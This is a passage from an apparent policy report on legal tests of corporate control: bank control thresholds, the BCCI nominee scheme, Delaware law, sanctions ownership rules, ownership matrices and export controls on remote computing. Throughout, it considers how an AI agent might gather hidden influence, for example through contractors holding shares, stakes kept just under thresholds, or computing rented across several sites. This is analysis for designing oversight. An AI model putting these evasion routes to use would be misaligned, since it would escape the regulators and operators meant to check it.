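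This sliding scale is more realistic than one fixed line, but it tests each tie separately. An investor could hold 14.9 percent of the votes, 24 percent of the board, 33 percent of total equity and contracts worth 4.9 percent of expenses without triggering any presumption. Together, these ties might give it more influence than an investor who barely triggers one presumption. The Federal Reserve observed in 2019 that investors who want to avoid holding-company status typically structure their investments around the definition. An AI agent could recalculate every percentage before signing each contract, so a test for agents would need some way to combine ties that each fall just below a threshold.

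The Federal Reserve's draft rule also counted business relationships that were large for either the investor or the target company. Commenters objected that a contract worth a tenth of the investor's revenue gives the investor a reason to seek influence but no way to get it. The final rule counts only how large the business is for the target. The same reasoning would suit a test for AI agents, because an official can more easily measure how much a firm depends on an agent than determine what the agent is trying to achieve.

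### The 10 percent presumption and acting in concert

The Bank Holding Company Act applies to companies, while the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 also covers individuals. The 1978 act requires a buyer to notify the bank's federal regulator before acquiring control, and the regulator can object. This review does not make the buyer a bank holding company, so lawmakers could set a lower threshold for control.

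The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, regulates many smaller banks. According to its *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024), the FDIC presumes that a buyer who reaches 10 percent of a class of voting shares has acquired control if nobody else holds more or if the bank has registered its shares under the Securities Exchange Act. A buyer who reaches 10 percent of a listed bank's voting shares is therefore presumed to control it even if another shareholder has 20 percent.

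The threshold applies to the combined holdings of people acting in concert. Regulation Y, the Federal Reserve's rulebook for bank holding companies, defines acting in concert as knowingly taking part in a joint activity, or in parallel action toward a common goal of acquiring control, even without an express agreement. Regulators presume concerted action in certain relationships, including those between close relatives, companies under common control, a company and its controlling shareholder or managers, and people with an agreement about buying, voting or transferring the shares.

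If three siblings each bought 4 percent of a bank, the regulator would presume that they were a group holding 12 percent, and the siblings would have to show that they were acting separately. Under securities law, somebody must first find evidence of an understanding between them. The presumption saves the bank regulator that work, but it also burdens some relatives who never discuss their investments.

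The presumptions would be useful against contractors who hold shares for one AI agent, if a regulator could find the agreements. The underlying definition requires knowing participation, so it fits these contractors less well than attribution does.

### Index funds and promises of passivity

The 10 percent presumption has applied to investors whom Congress probably did not have in mind. An index fund buys shares in every company in a list such as the S&P 500, so its holdings grow as savers put money into it. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, whom the FDIC cites, estimated that Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held a median stake of 21.9 percent in S&P 500 companies at the end of 2021 and cast 24.9 percent of the votes at annual meetings.

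Regulators have let these managers hold more than 10 percent of a bank if they promised to remain passive. The Federal Reserve stopped asking most investors for its standard passivity commitments in 2020 but kept them for mutual fund groups. The FDIC largely deferred to the Federal Reserve on banks whose parent companies the Federal Reserve supervised. According to a draft board resolution of the FDIC (2024), several fund groups had proposed raising some holdings to 24.9 percent, with seats on the board, without being treated as in control.

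Two members of the FDIC's board from different parties, Jonathan McKernan and Rohit Chopra, pressed for closer supervision. Vanguard signed a new agreement on December 27, 2024, replacing one from 2019. Its funds, officers and directors must together hold less than 15 percent of any class of a covered bank's voting shares unless Vanguard files a notice, and each fund must hold less than 10 percent. Vanguard may vote and talk to managers, but it may not seek a board seat, propose directors, solicit proxies, file shareholder proposals or try to influence decisions on matters such as lending, dividends, prices and staff. It also may not pressure a bank by threatening to sell its shares, although the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule contains no presumption against such threats.

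The agreement relies heavily on records. Vanguard must take detailed minutes of every meeting with a covered bank's directors or senior managers, keep them for seven years and give them to the FDIC on request. It must also list its holdings of 9 percent or more, report breaches and certify its compliance every year, and hire an outside auditor every third year. The FDIC can take enforcement action over a violation. Banking Dive notes that the agreement does not cover the big banks that the Federal Reserve regulates.

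The FDIC sent BlackRock a nearly identical text within an hour of publishing Vanguard's. According to Fortune's *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares* (2025), BlackRock had already argued that its agreement with the Federal Reserve made another one unnecessary. It reportedly missed the first deadline, January 10, 2025. In American Banker's *FDIC grants BlackRock extension to strike deal on bank control*, unnamed sources say that missing the next deadline could have led to a formal investigation with subpoenas.

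American Banker's *FDIC proposes overhaul of Change in Bank Control Act notice process* describes a broader reform, proposed in 2024, under which large funds could no longer certify their own passivity and examiners would study their actual dealings with banks. The FDIC withdrew the plan in March 2025, after a change of leadership, so in 2026 the system still rests on individual agreements. Either side can end Vanguard's agreement with 120 days' notice. If neither does, the second annual certification is due on December 27, 2026, and the first outside audit a year later.

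Passivity agreements let an investor keep a large holding but restrict how the investor uses it. An operator could make a similar promise for an AI agent that manages shares, and could log every message the agent sends, which would give a more complete record than meeting minutes. Someone outside the firm would still have to read the logs. An agent might also influence a bank without sending a message, if the bank's managers knew how it voted and adjusted their plans accordingly.

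### BCCI and First American

All these tests depend on regulators knowing who holds a bank's shares and on what terms. For most of the 1980s, regulators did not know this about First American Bankshares, one of the largest banking groups in Washington, D.C.

The hidden owner was the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972 with backing from the ruler of Abu Dhabi and Bank of America. BCCI had its legal seat in Luxembourg and did much of its business through the Cayman Islands, and no single regulator supervised the whole group.

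In late 1977 and early 1978, four Middle Eastern clients of BCCI bought almost 20 percent of First American's predecessor, Financial General Bankshares, each staying just under 5 percent. The SEC charged that they and BCCI were an undisclosed group. In March 1978 they settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to make an offer to all shareholders.

For the takeover, the investors set up Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), a Netherlands Antilles company that would own the banks through other holding companies. CCAH's shareholders included Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence, Faisal al-Fulaij, a former chairman of Kuwait Airways, and investors from Abu Dhabi. The investors needed approval from the Federal Reserve, whose officials already suspected that BCCI was involved.

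At a hearing in April 1981, the investors and their lawyers told regulators that the investors were buying the bank for themselves, with their own money, and that BCCI would not own or run it. Their lead lawyer was Clark Clifford, a former US secretary of defense. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase that August. The investors took over in April 1982, with Clifford as chairman and his law partner Robert Altman as president of the renamed company.

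In reality BCCI had lent several of the shareholders the purchase price, taken the shares as security and promised that they would not have to repay the loans themselves. It also held powers of attorney and share transfers that they had signed in blank, so it could vote or move the shares when it wished. These shareholders were nominees, registered as owners but with almost nothing at risk. By the end of the 1980s BCCI controlled about 60 percent of CCAH in this way, far above the 25 percent threshold.

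The secret lasted almost nine years after the takeover. American examiners inspected First American's own banks, but the loan files that would have exposed BCCI were in its offices abroad. Investigations by the Manhattan district attorney and a report by BCCI's auditors in 1990 revealed the loans. In March 1991 the Federal Reserve ordered BCCI to give up its interest in First American. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down that July over a much larger fraud, and the Federal Reserve sought a $200 million penalty.

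BCCI's liquidators pleaded guilty to racketeering in December 1991 and forfeited its American assets, worth about $550 million. Adham pleaded guilty in 1992 and agreed to pay $105 million. Clifford and Altman maintained that BCCI had deceived them too. A New York jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Clifford, who was in poor health. First Union, another American bank, bought First American the same year.

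Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, who investigated the case, concluded in *The BCCI Affair* (1992) that in 1981 the Federal Reserve had substantial circumstantial evidence of BCCI's role but accepted the investors' assurances. BCCI's arrangement already met the existing definition of control, so a stricter one would not have helped. Regulators needed the loan agreements. In the shop example, too, the decisive evidence would be the contractor's agreement and the agent's messages.

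### Should a fixed line rule control out?

Judges disagree about what counts as control even when the facts are known. In Delaware, a shareholder who has control owes duties to the other shareholders and may have to prove in court that a deal they made with the company was fair.

*How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster 2026) describes two schools among Delaware judges over the past two decades. The functional school treats control as a question of fact and considers votes, contracts, powerful jobs and past behaviour together. The formal school focuses on votes and the board, gives little weight to contracts and requires influence comparable to that of a majority owner. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, has written functional decisions himself.

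Two cases show how far apart the schools are. In 1938 the court found that Charles Guth controlled the candy company Loft with probably about 11 percent of its shares. Guth was its president and had won a bitter proxy fight, and almost no director was willing to question him. In the second case, an affiliate of the investment firm KKR managed the day-to-day operations of a company called KKR Financial under contract. The court dismissed the claim that KKR controlled the company in 2014, because the complaint did not show that KKR controlled the board. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a contract to manage another company's operations creates a presumption of control even if the manager owns no shares. An AI agent that ran a company under contract would be in KKR's position.

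In March 2025 Delaware's legislature largely adopted the formal view. Under its statute, a shareholder is controlling only if they have a majority of the votes, can elect a majority of the directors, or have at least one-third of the votes plus managerial authority that together give them the power of a majority owner. The change followed two disputed decisions about Elon Musk. In one, in 2024, the court found that Musk controlled Tesla in relation to a pay deal while holding about 22 percent of its shares, a stake too small to meet the new definition.

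Supporters of the formal approach worry that if control is always a question of fact, judges can rarely dismiss cases early, and companies may pay to settle weak claims. Laster names several of the scholars and former judges who attacked the functional decisions as new and anomalous, including Jill Fisch, Steven Davidoff Solomon, Stephen Bainbridge and Leo Strine, who had written some of the formal school's leading opinions.

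Laster responds to the charge of novelty by surveying American statutes on securities, utilities, investment funds, banking, insurance and takeovers. None of the statutes with purposes similar to Delaware's rules out control below one-third of the votes, and many presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent. The US Supreme Court twice rejected a one-third minimum in the 1930s, and in 1946 the SEC found that a shareholder with 3 percent and close ties to the dominant family had control.

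The survey disproves the claim that the functional approach is new, but it does not show which approach works better. Laster accepts that the merits are open to debate. The comparison is also imperfect, because a bank investor can ask the Federal Reserve for guidance on control before signing a contract, while a Delaware shareholder may learn whether it has control only after years of litigation.

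For limits on AI agents, the most useful point in the dispute is whether a fixed threshold establishes control or rules it out. In bank law, a 25 percent holding establishes control, and regulators can still investigate smaller holdings. Delaware's one-third threshold rules out control for anyone below it who cannot elect most of the board. With a minimum of that kind, an operator would know exactly how many votes an agent could gather without being found to have control, whatever contracts it held. Lawmakers could get most of the predictability that the formal school wants by presuming no control at low levels, as the Federal Reserve does below 10 percent, and letting evidence rebut the presumption.

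### Microsoft, OpenAI and influence by contract

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI tested how a facts-based rule applies to a company with great influence but few formal powers. British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over another firm's policy, de facto control of that policy, and a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of votes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal when a company reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one.

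Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and it had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. It received a claim on future profits in return for most of its money, but had no vote on OpenAI's board.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, but Altman returned to OpenAI within days, with a largely new board. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The CMA began asking in December 2023 whether Microsoft's control had increased.

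The CMA did not reach a decision until March 2025, when it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. It therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA gave weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's merger work, said the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

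The Federal Reserve's table would probably have missed much of this influence too. Payments for computing made up far more than 10 percent of OpenAI's expenses, but the presumption for business relationships also requires 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and the rule does not count a non-voting observer as a director. The one-third test for total equity might have applied, depending on how an official classified the claim on profits. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, while OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. A stake of that size in a bank would exceed the 25 percent threshold if the shares carried votes.

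Under the 2020 rule, the Federal Reserve may still raise concerns about a supplier like Microsoft if the business relationship is hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions, even if it falls below the percentages. A firm that let one AI agent run its ordering, accounts and customer service for several years could come to depend on it in the same way, even if neither the agent nor its operator ever held a share in the firm.

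## Layered companies: the 50 percent rules and the arithmetic of indirect ownership

The Federal Reserve can spend months studying one investor's ties to one bank, but sanctions officials cannot examine every company in the world that closely. They leave most of the checking to banks, shippers and exporters, who must decide each day whether a customer belongs to somebody on a government list. These firms need a test they can apply themselves, often with little more than a company register and an ownership chart. The United States uses an ownership threshold of 50 percent.

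There may be several companies between the person on the list and the customer, so the firms also need a way to trace ownership through layers. The choice of method can change the result. In a simple structure described below, four reasonable methods put the same person's stake in the same company at 98, 74, 49 and 0 percent.

### The American rule

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and companies whose property Americans must block, or freeze. Its 50 Percent Rule extends the freeze to unlisted companies. Under guidance issued in August 2014 (OFAC 2014), a company counts as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly.

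OFAC, unlike the SEC, adds together the stakes of all blocked persons whether or not they act as a group. If one blocked person owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 20 percent, the company is blocked.

An indirect stake counts only if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of each company it runs through. If they do, the whole stake counts, not just a share proportional to their ownership of those companies.

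A company is not blocked just because a blocked person controls it, even if that person owns 49 percent of it and picks its whole board. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate choice of clarity over reach. OFAC does warn that it may later list a company that a blocked person controls, and that a deal with such a company may really be a deal with that person.

Suppose a blocked person, P, owns 50 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. P's economic share of B is only 25 percent, but B is blocked because A is blocked and A's whole 50 percent stake counts. If B owned half of C and C owned half of D, D would also be blocked, even though P would be entitled to only 6.25 percent of its profits.

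Now suppose P owns 49 percent of A and 49 percent of B, and B owns the other 51 percent of A. When A pays $100 in dividends, P receives $49 directly and B receives $51, of which P's share is $24.99. P's economic share of A is therefore about 74 percent, yet A falls outside the 50 percent rule. Because P owns less than 50 percent of B, the rule does not attribute B's stake in A to P, and only P's direct 49 percent counts.

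Whether this result is a mistake depends on whether R, who owns the other 51 percent of B, is independent of P. R can choose B's board and, through B, A's board, with an economic share of only 26 percent. If R is independent, P has most of the economic share but can be outvoted in both companies, so a rule meant to identify P's control should not cover A. If R is P's employee and votes as P wishes, P controls both companies, even though the percentages are the same.

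### Ownership or control in Europe and Britain

The European Union and the United Kingdom also freeze the property of companies that a listed person controls. The EU sets its ownership threshold at 50 percent and adds together the stakes of listed people. In an example that The Insider, an investigative news site, takes from EU guidance, two listed people with 30 and 25 percent of a company bring it under the sanctions. EU guidance also lists signs of control, including the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets, and dominant influence exercised through a front company. R's obedience in the triangle could therefore bring A under EU sanctions if a bank or an official found out.

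The British ownership test requires *more than* 50 percent of the shares or votes, so a company that a listed person owns exactly half of can meet the American test but not the British one. British officials also do not simply add the stakes of separate listed people unless those people have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights. But the British control test is broad and covers anyone who could reasonably be expected, if they chose, to get a company's affairs conducted as they wished, in most cases or in significant respects and by whatever means.

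English judges soon disagreed about how broadly to read this test. In October 2023, in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*, the Court of Appeal indicated in a non-binding passage that control could come from political office. On that reading, President Putin might control much of the Russian economy. The following month, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge declined to treat a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil as controlled by Putin. The judge read the test as covering influence a person already has, even if they seldom use it, but not influence they are only in a position to acquire.

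The disagreement matters for AI agents because a persuasive agent might be able to recruit hundreds of contractors in a week. A test that counted everything an agent could bring under its direction would give an enormous figure for any capable agent, even one that had never recruited anybody. The narrower *Litasco* reading would count only the contractors who already follow the agent's directions.

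### Four ways to count through layers

Economists and lawyers use several methods to turn a chart of shareholdings into one number. The table shows the results of four of them for P's position in the chain and in the triangle, assuming that each company in the chain has one other shareholder, who owns the remaining half.

| Method | P's stake in B (chain) | P's stake in A (triangle) |
|---|---|---|
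| US 50 percent rule | 50 percent, so B is blocked | 49 percent, so A is not blocked |
| Multiplying along the chain | 25 percent | 74 percent |
| Weakest link | 50 percent | 98 percent |
| Voting power | One third | None |

P's claim on the company's profits is the product of the percentages along each ownership route from P to the company, added up across all routes. This figure is exact for dividends but a poor guide to control. Someone who owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third, can choose the boards of all three, but their multiplied share of the third company is only 13 percent.

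Under the weakest-link rule, a person's control through a chain of companies equals the smallest percentage stake in the chain. If a family owns 11 percent of a company that owns 21 percent of another, it has a claim on about 2 percent of the second company's profits but 11 percent of the control. Stijn Claessens, Simeon Djankov and Larry Lang used this rule in 2000 to study 2,980 companies in nine East Asian economies, where families often control long chains of listed firms. They found that more than two-thirds of the companies had a single controlling shareholder.

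The weakest-link rule can exaggerate control when several routes lead to the same company. In the triangle, P has a direct stake of 49 percent and a second route whose weakest link is also 49 percent, so the rule gives P 98 percent of the control of A. It gives R 51 percent, for a total of 149 percent. The rule also does not account for who holds the rest of the shares. A stake of 49 percent counts as 49 percent whether the other 51 percent belongs to one rival or to 10,000 savers who never vote.

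Voting-power indices are meant to deal with this second problem by measuring how often a shareholder's vote would decide the outcome. Suppose three people own 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company, and decisions need more than half of the votes. No one can win alone, but any two can win together, even if one of them is the 2 percent holder.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published an index of voting power in 1954. To calculate it, one imagines the shareholders joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each shareholder's arrival gives the coalition a majority. If three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 percent, the second to arrive always creates the majority. Each comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has one third of the power, although one of them owns only 2 percent of the shares. The index that John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 counts the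 coalitions that a member could turn from winning to losing by leaving, and it also gives each of the three one third. If one large holder bought just over 1 percent of the company's shares from the other, the buyer would have all the power and the other two shareholders would have none.

In the triangle, R has a majority of B, and B has a majority of A, so P's vote never decides anything and P's power is zero. In the chain, nothing can pass in B unless P, P's partner in A and the other owner of B all agree. Each of the three has a veto, so each has one third of the power.

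These indices depend heavily on an assumption about how people vote. Suppose one investor owns 20 percent of a company and 800 others own 0.1 percent each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the large investor about 25 percent of the power. The Banzhaf index gives close to 100 percent because it assumes each small holder votes by coin toss, so their votes nearly cancel out and the large investor almost always decides. Both indices also treat every alliance as equally plausible. If the 2 percent holder in the 49/49/2 company works for one of the large holders, that large holder in practice controls 51 percent, and it is wrong to assign each of the three holders one third of the power.

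An investigator who wants to know who profits from a company should multiply the ownership percentages at each layer. Voting power is a better guide to who can direct the company, but only after the investigator has found out which shareholders take instructions from others. The American rule avoids both calculations and is much easier to apply, but it makes predictable errors.

### When companies own each other

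Tracing routes by hand becomes impossible when companies own shares in each other, because a route can go round a loop forever. The usual solution is a matrix, W, which is a table with a row for each owner and a column for each company. Each entry is the fraction of the company that the owner holds directly.

Multiplying W by itself gives W², which contains every stake that runs through one company in between. W³ contains the stakes that run through two, and so on. The table of total direct and indirect stakes, known as integrated ownership, is the sum

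W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The right-hand side lets a computer find the endless sum in one calculation, provided that no group of companies wholly owns itself.

Suppose A and B each own half of the other, P owns the other half of A, and Q owns the other half of B. P's direct stake in A is 50 percent. The route from P to A to B and back to A adds 12.5 percent, another trip round the loop adds about 3.1 percent, and the total approaches 66.7 percent. P also ends up with 33.3 percent of B. Q ends up with 66.7 percent of B and 33.3 percent of A, so P and Q together own exactly 100 percent of each company, and the formula is correct for outside owners.

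The formula overstates ownership between companies inside the loop. It gives A two thirds of B, even though A owns only half of B's shares, because it counts the route that returns to A and sets out again as extra ownership. Economists corrected this in the 1990s by leaving out routes that pass back through the owner whose stake they are measuring, which brings A's share of B back to 50 percent.

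The same formula can also mislead when it is used to measure control. Suppose A owns all of B, B owns 99 percent of A, and P owns the other 1 percent of A. The formula gives P 100 percent of both companies. This is right for profits, since nobody else outside the loop can receive a dividend. But P has only 1 percent of the votes in A. Unless the law stops B from voting its shares in A, as it does in some countries, the managers of the two companies can keep re-electing each other.

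*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) identifies this problem and proposes a remedy. Its method calculates the loop first and then passes to outside holders only the part of it that the loop's members do not own themselves. If control is proportional to shares, the method assigns P 1 percent of the two companies' combined revenue.

The 50 Percent Rule handles loops more crudely. A compliance officer can start with the people on the list, add every company in which they own at least half, and repeat with the expanded list until no new company appears. If P were a blocked person, this procedure would add neither company, so both would stay unblocked even though P would receive all of their distributed profits.

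### The 737 shareholders

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston of ETH Zurich developed their method to measure who controls the world's transnational companies. They took 43,060 such companies in 116 countries from 2007 data in Orbis, a commercial database, and followed every recorded shareholding upwards and downwards. The resulting network had 600,508 people and companies and just over a million ownership ties.

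They then converted shares into control. In their main model, a holder with more than 50 percent of a company has all the control and everyone else has none. They checked the results against two alternatives, one in which control is proportional to shares and one in which it is proportional to the square of each holding, which favours a shareholder much larger than the rest. In a company split 49/49/2, the squared model gives each large holder almost 50 percent of the control and the small one less than 0.1 percent, while the voting-power indices give the small one a third.

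A holder's "network control" is the total revenue of the companies it controls, directly or through other companies. Vitali and colleagues found that 737 holders, 0.6 percent of the total, had 80 percent of this control. Revenue was less concentrated, with the largest 4.35 percent of holders accounting for 80 percent of it. Nearly 40 percent of all network control belonged to 147 companies tied together by shares in one another. They were part of a tightly connected core of companies, three quarters of which were financial firms. The results were similar in all three models.

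The press reported the findings as proof that a few banks run the world economy, and critics objected to inferring control from share ownership. Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, told *New Scientist* in 2011 that ownership does not always amount to control, since fund managers hold most shares and may or may not influence the companies. A manager that holds shares for millions of savers looks the same in the data as an owner who wants to choose the chief executive. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that financial institutions may not invest to exert control, though they cite evidence that some do. They also accept that no study had shown the core acting as a bloc.

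Their measure also counts some revenue more than once. If a holding company wholly owns a second company, which wholly owns a factory, the factory's revenue counts once for the second company and again for the holding company. The 80 percent is therefore a share of an inflated total. The measure also leaves out a company's control of its own business. Walmart, one of the world's largest companies by revenue, scored zero because it held no shares in other transnational companies.

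The study shows that ownership data for hundreds of thousands of companies can be used to rank who could have influence, which would help in deciding where to investigate. It does not establish that anyone in the ranking uses that influence. The ranking also depends on the records naming the real owners, and people with a reason to hide often change the records.

### Stakes of 49 percent, and wives, nephews and managers

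Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave hundreds of wealthy people such a reason. A lawyer told Financial Advisor that someone facing sanctions might put shares in the names of a daughter, a wife or employees to avoid appearing in documents as the majority owner. Several owners did something similar within weeks of the invasion.

- *Alfa-Bank.* In March 2022 two sanctioned shareholders of the bank's parent company, ABH Holdings, transferred their shares to a fellow shareholder, Andrei Kosogov. According to the research firm Kharon, his stake rose from 3.9 to about 41 percent, and press reports valued the transfers at more than $4 billion. The sanctioned shareholders who remained, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, held 32 and 12.4 percent, a total of 44.4 percent. Before the transfers, the four had held more than 80 percent.
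- *Ros Agro.* Vadim Moshkovich reduced his stake in this farming company to below 50 percent before sanctions reached him, according to NDTV.
- *EuroChem.* Andrey Melnichenko was the beneficiary of a Cypriot trust that held 90 percent of this fertiliser producer. Hollingsworth (2022) reports that he gave up that position on March 8, 2022, and that his wife became the new beneficiary. The EU sanctioned him the next day. It added his wife to its list that June.

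The practice predates the war. Kharon found in corporate records that past and current managers of Viktor Vekselberg's Renova Group took over his shares in several companies after the United States sanctioned him in 2018. Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in the energy and metals group En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45, and OFAC took the group off its list in January 2019. OFAC also limited Deripaska to 35 percent of the votes and required changes to the board. It therefore applied a test of control when it negotiated with one company, although it does not expect banks to apply one to all their customers.

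Research on larger groups of owners suggests these were not isolated cases. Russia.Post describes a study by Shvetsova in which a high proportion of sanctioned billionaires transferred ownership to people connected with them. Owners most often made such changes, including transfers to trusts, after the United States listed them, especially when the EU took similar measures. That pattern fits the idea that owners reorganise when sanctions would cost them most, but the United States also tends to list owners who have more assets to move.

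Many companies seem to have needed little reorganisation. The University of Mannheim Business School's *Updated Working Paper* summarises research by John Gallemore, Jinhwan Kim, Marcel Olbert and Iman Taghaddosinejad on the international networks of companies linked to Russian oligarchs. The networks stayed largely stable under sanctions, with some restructuring through tax havens, and the effect on their access to institutional investors was limited. Gelfand (2026), in *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia’s Oligarchs*, calls the companies' method "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that they exploit differences between countries' rules.

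Ownership records cannot show which of these transfers were genuine. Kosogov was a long-standing business partner who may really have acquired the shares. An owner who does sell has done what sanctions are partly meant to achieve. The records also omit anyone who hid a stake from the start by declaring a false owner. But the known cases show that owners of very large companies can get their recorded stakes below a published threshold within days.

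### From a fixed line to red flags

OFAC has responded by paying more attention to what happens after a transfer. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), published on March 31, defines a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property only on paper. One oligarch, for example, transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his minor children. The United States sanctioned the company and the foundations in 2024 on the ground that Potanin controlled them.

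The guidance lists seven warning signs:

1. A price or terms that unrelated parties would not have agreed
2. A transfer to a relative or close associate
3. No clear business purpose, or a new owner with no relevant experience
4. Needlessly complex structures in high-risk countries
5. Continued involvement of the blocked person
6. A transfer close to the date of the sanctions
7. Evasive answers about the person's role

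Melnichenko's change of beneficiary would show at least two of these signs, since it favoured his wife and came one day before the EU sanctioned him. No single sign is decisive, and OFAC tells firms to consider all the circumstances. The guidance does not have the force of law, but earlier penalties show how costly a wrong judgment can be. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, almost $216 million. The firm had managed a sanctioned Russian's investment through his nephew, knowing that the nephew was his proxy, and had failed to comply with a subpoena.

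Davis Polk argues that the guidance erodes the 50 Percent Rule. Firms had understood that a company less than 50 percent owned by sanctioned people was not blocked, even if a sanctioned person controlled it. OFAC had always made an exception for sham sales, but Davis Polk took this to mean sales in which the seller secretly kept an *ownership* interest. Under the new guidance, an ability to direct or benefit from the property may be enough. Davis Polk adds that some penalised firms had relied on legal advice based on the published rule, and that many of the warning signs have innocent explanations. Rich people put money in trust for their children for ordinary reasons, and an honest sale is likely to happen around the time of sanctions because that is when the owner has to sell.

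Both concerns are reasonable. A bank can't investigate every customer's family, and changing the rule afterwards is unfair to those who relied on it. But a rule that ignored Potanin's foundations would encourage other sanctioned owners to set up similar ones. OFAC compromises by keeping the 50 percent threshold for ordinary customers and reserving the wider inquiry for property that a blocked person is known to have owned before.

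That compromise would only partly work for AI agents. If an account an agent used last month is now in a contractor's name, it would deserve a closer look, much like an oligarch's former jet. But a company that a contractor forms for the agent has no earlier owner to raise suspicion.

### The Affiliates Rule

US export officials adopted the same arithmetic in 2025 and then suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the Entity List of organisations, mostly foreign, that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. For many years a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and order through it until BIS listed that subsidiary too.

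BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect at the end of September 2025. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they together own 50 percent or more. BIS borrowed the threshold from OFAC so that exporters could use the checks they already had. In one of the rule's examples, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of company C, a total of 50 percent, so C is restricted. C owns half of company D, so D is restricted too. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

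BIS was stricter than OFAC about missing information. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but could not find out how much, the exporter had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception that applied. Exporters were liable even for innocent mistakes. A significant minority stake or shared directors did not trigger the restrictions but called for further checks. For AI agents, a similar rule would put the burden of a company's hidden structure on the firms that deal with the company, and they could refuse to serve it if they could not trace its instructions.

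BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but days before then, BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In the meantime, legally separate subsidiaries are outside the list again unless BIS names them. Because the suspension was part of a trade deal, we can infer little from it about whether the rule worked.

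### Renting computing power from abroad

Checking who owns a buyer does not restrict companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced AI chips could therefore rent time on the same chips in another country's data centre.

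BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap, effective November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain customers. The rule covers customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company like its parent, no matter how many companies stand between them.

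An ultimate parent is easy to identify when each company in a chain wholly owns the next, but harder to identify for a company with a 49/49/2 split, or for A in the triangle, where P gets most of the profits and R has the votes. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct or indirect ownership *or control* by people in the countries concerned, which is a wider inquiry than the Affiliates Rule's percentage test.

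"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. This is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work through a network. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the threshold by splitting one large customer's work among many small sites. A licence is also needed if a data centre starts providing this much computing power to such customers after the chips have arrived, and centres that already did so have 90 days to obtain one.

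On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. That may be ordinary caution, but it also shows how operators will test the threshold by dividing their computing. Three unconnected data centres could each provide 10 million units without any crossing it.

Of these rules, the remote-access rule comes closest to what a limit on AI agents would have to measure, because it counts resources a customer can use without owning. But it attributes that use to a company with an address and a parent. If an AI agent rented computing power through five contractors in five countries, the rule would treat each contractor as a separate customer, and tracing their parent companies would not lead to the agent.

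## Foreign-ownership caps: nominees, contracts and "actual control"

Foreign-ownership caps limit how much of a country's companies foreigners can own, often in industries such as airlines, telecommunications and mining. An investor who reaches a cap has to stop buying shares or find another way to gain ownership or control.

Foreign investors usually get around ownership caps through a citizen. The investor can leave the shares in a local partner's name and obtain control through a loan, a management contract or a right of veto. A percentage limit cannot prevent this because the shareholdings comply with it. Many states therefore add a facts-based test, which lets officials reject a company that meets the limit but that foreigners control in practice.

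### The American airline test

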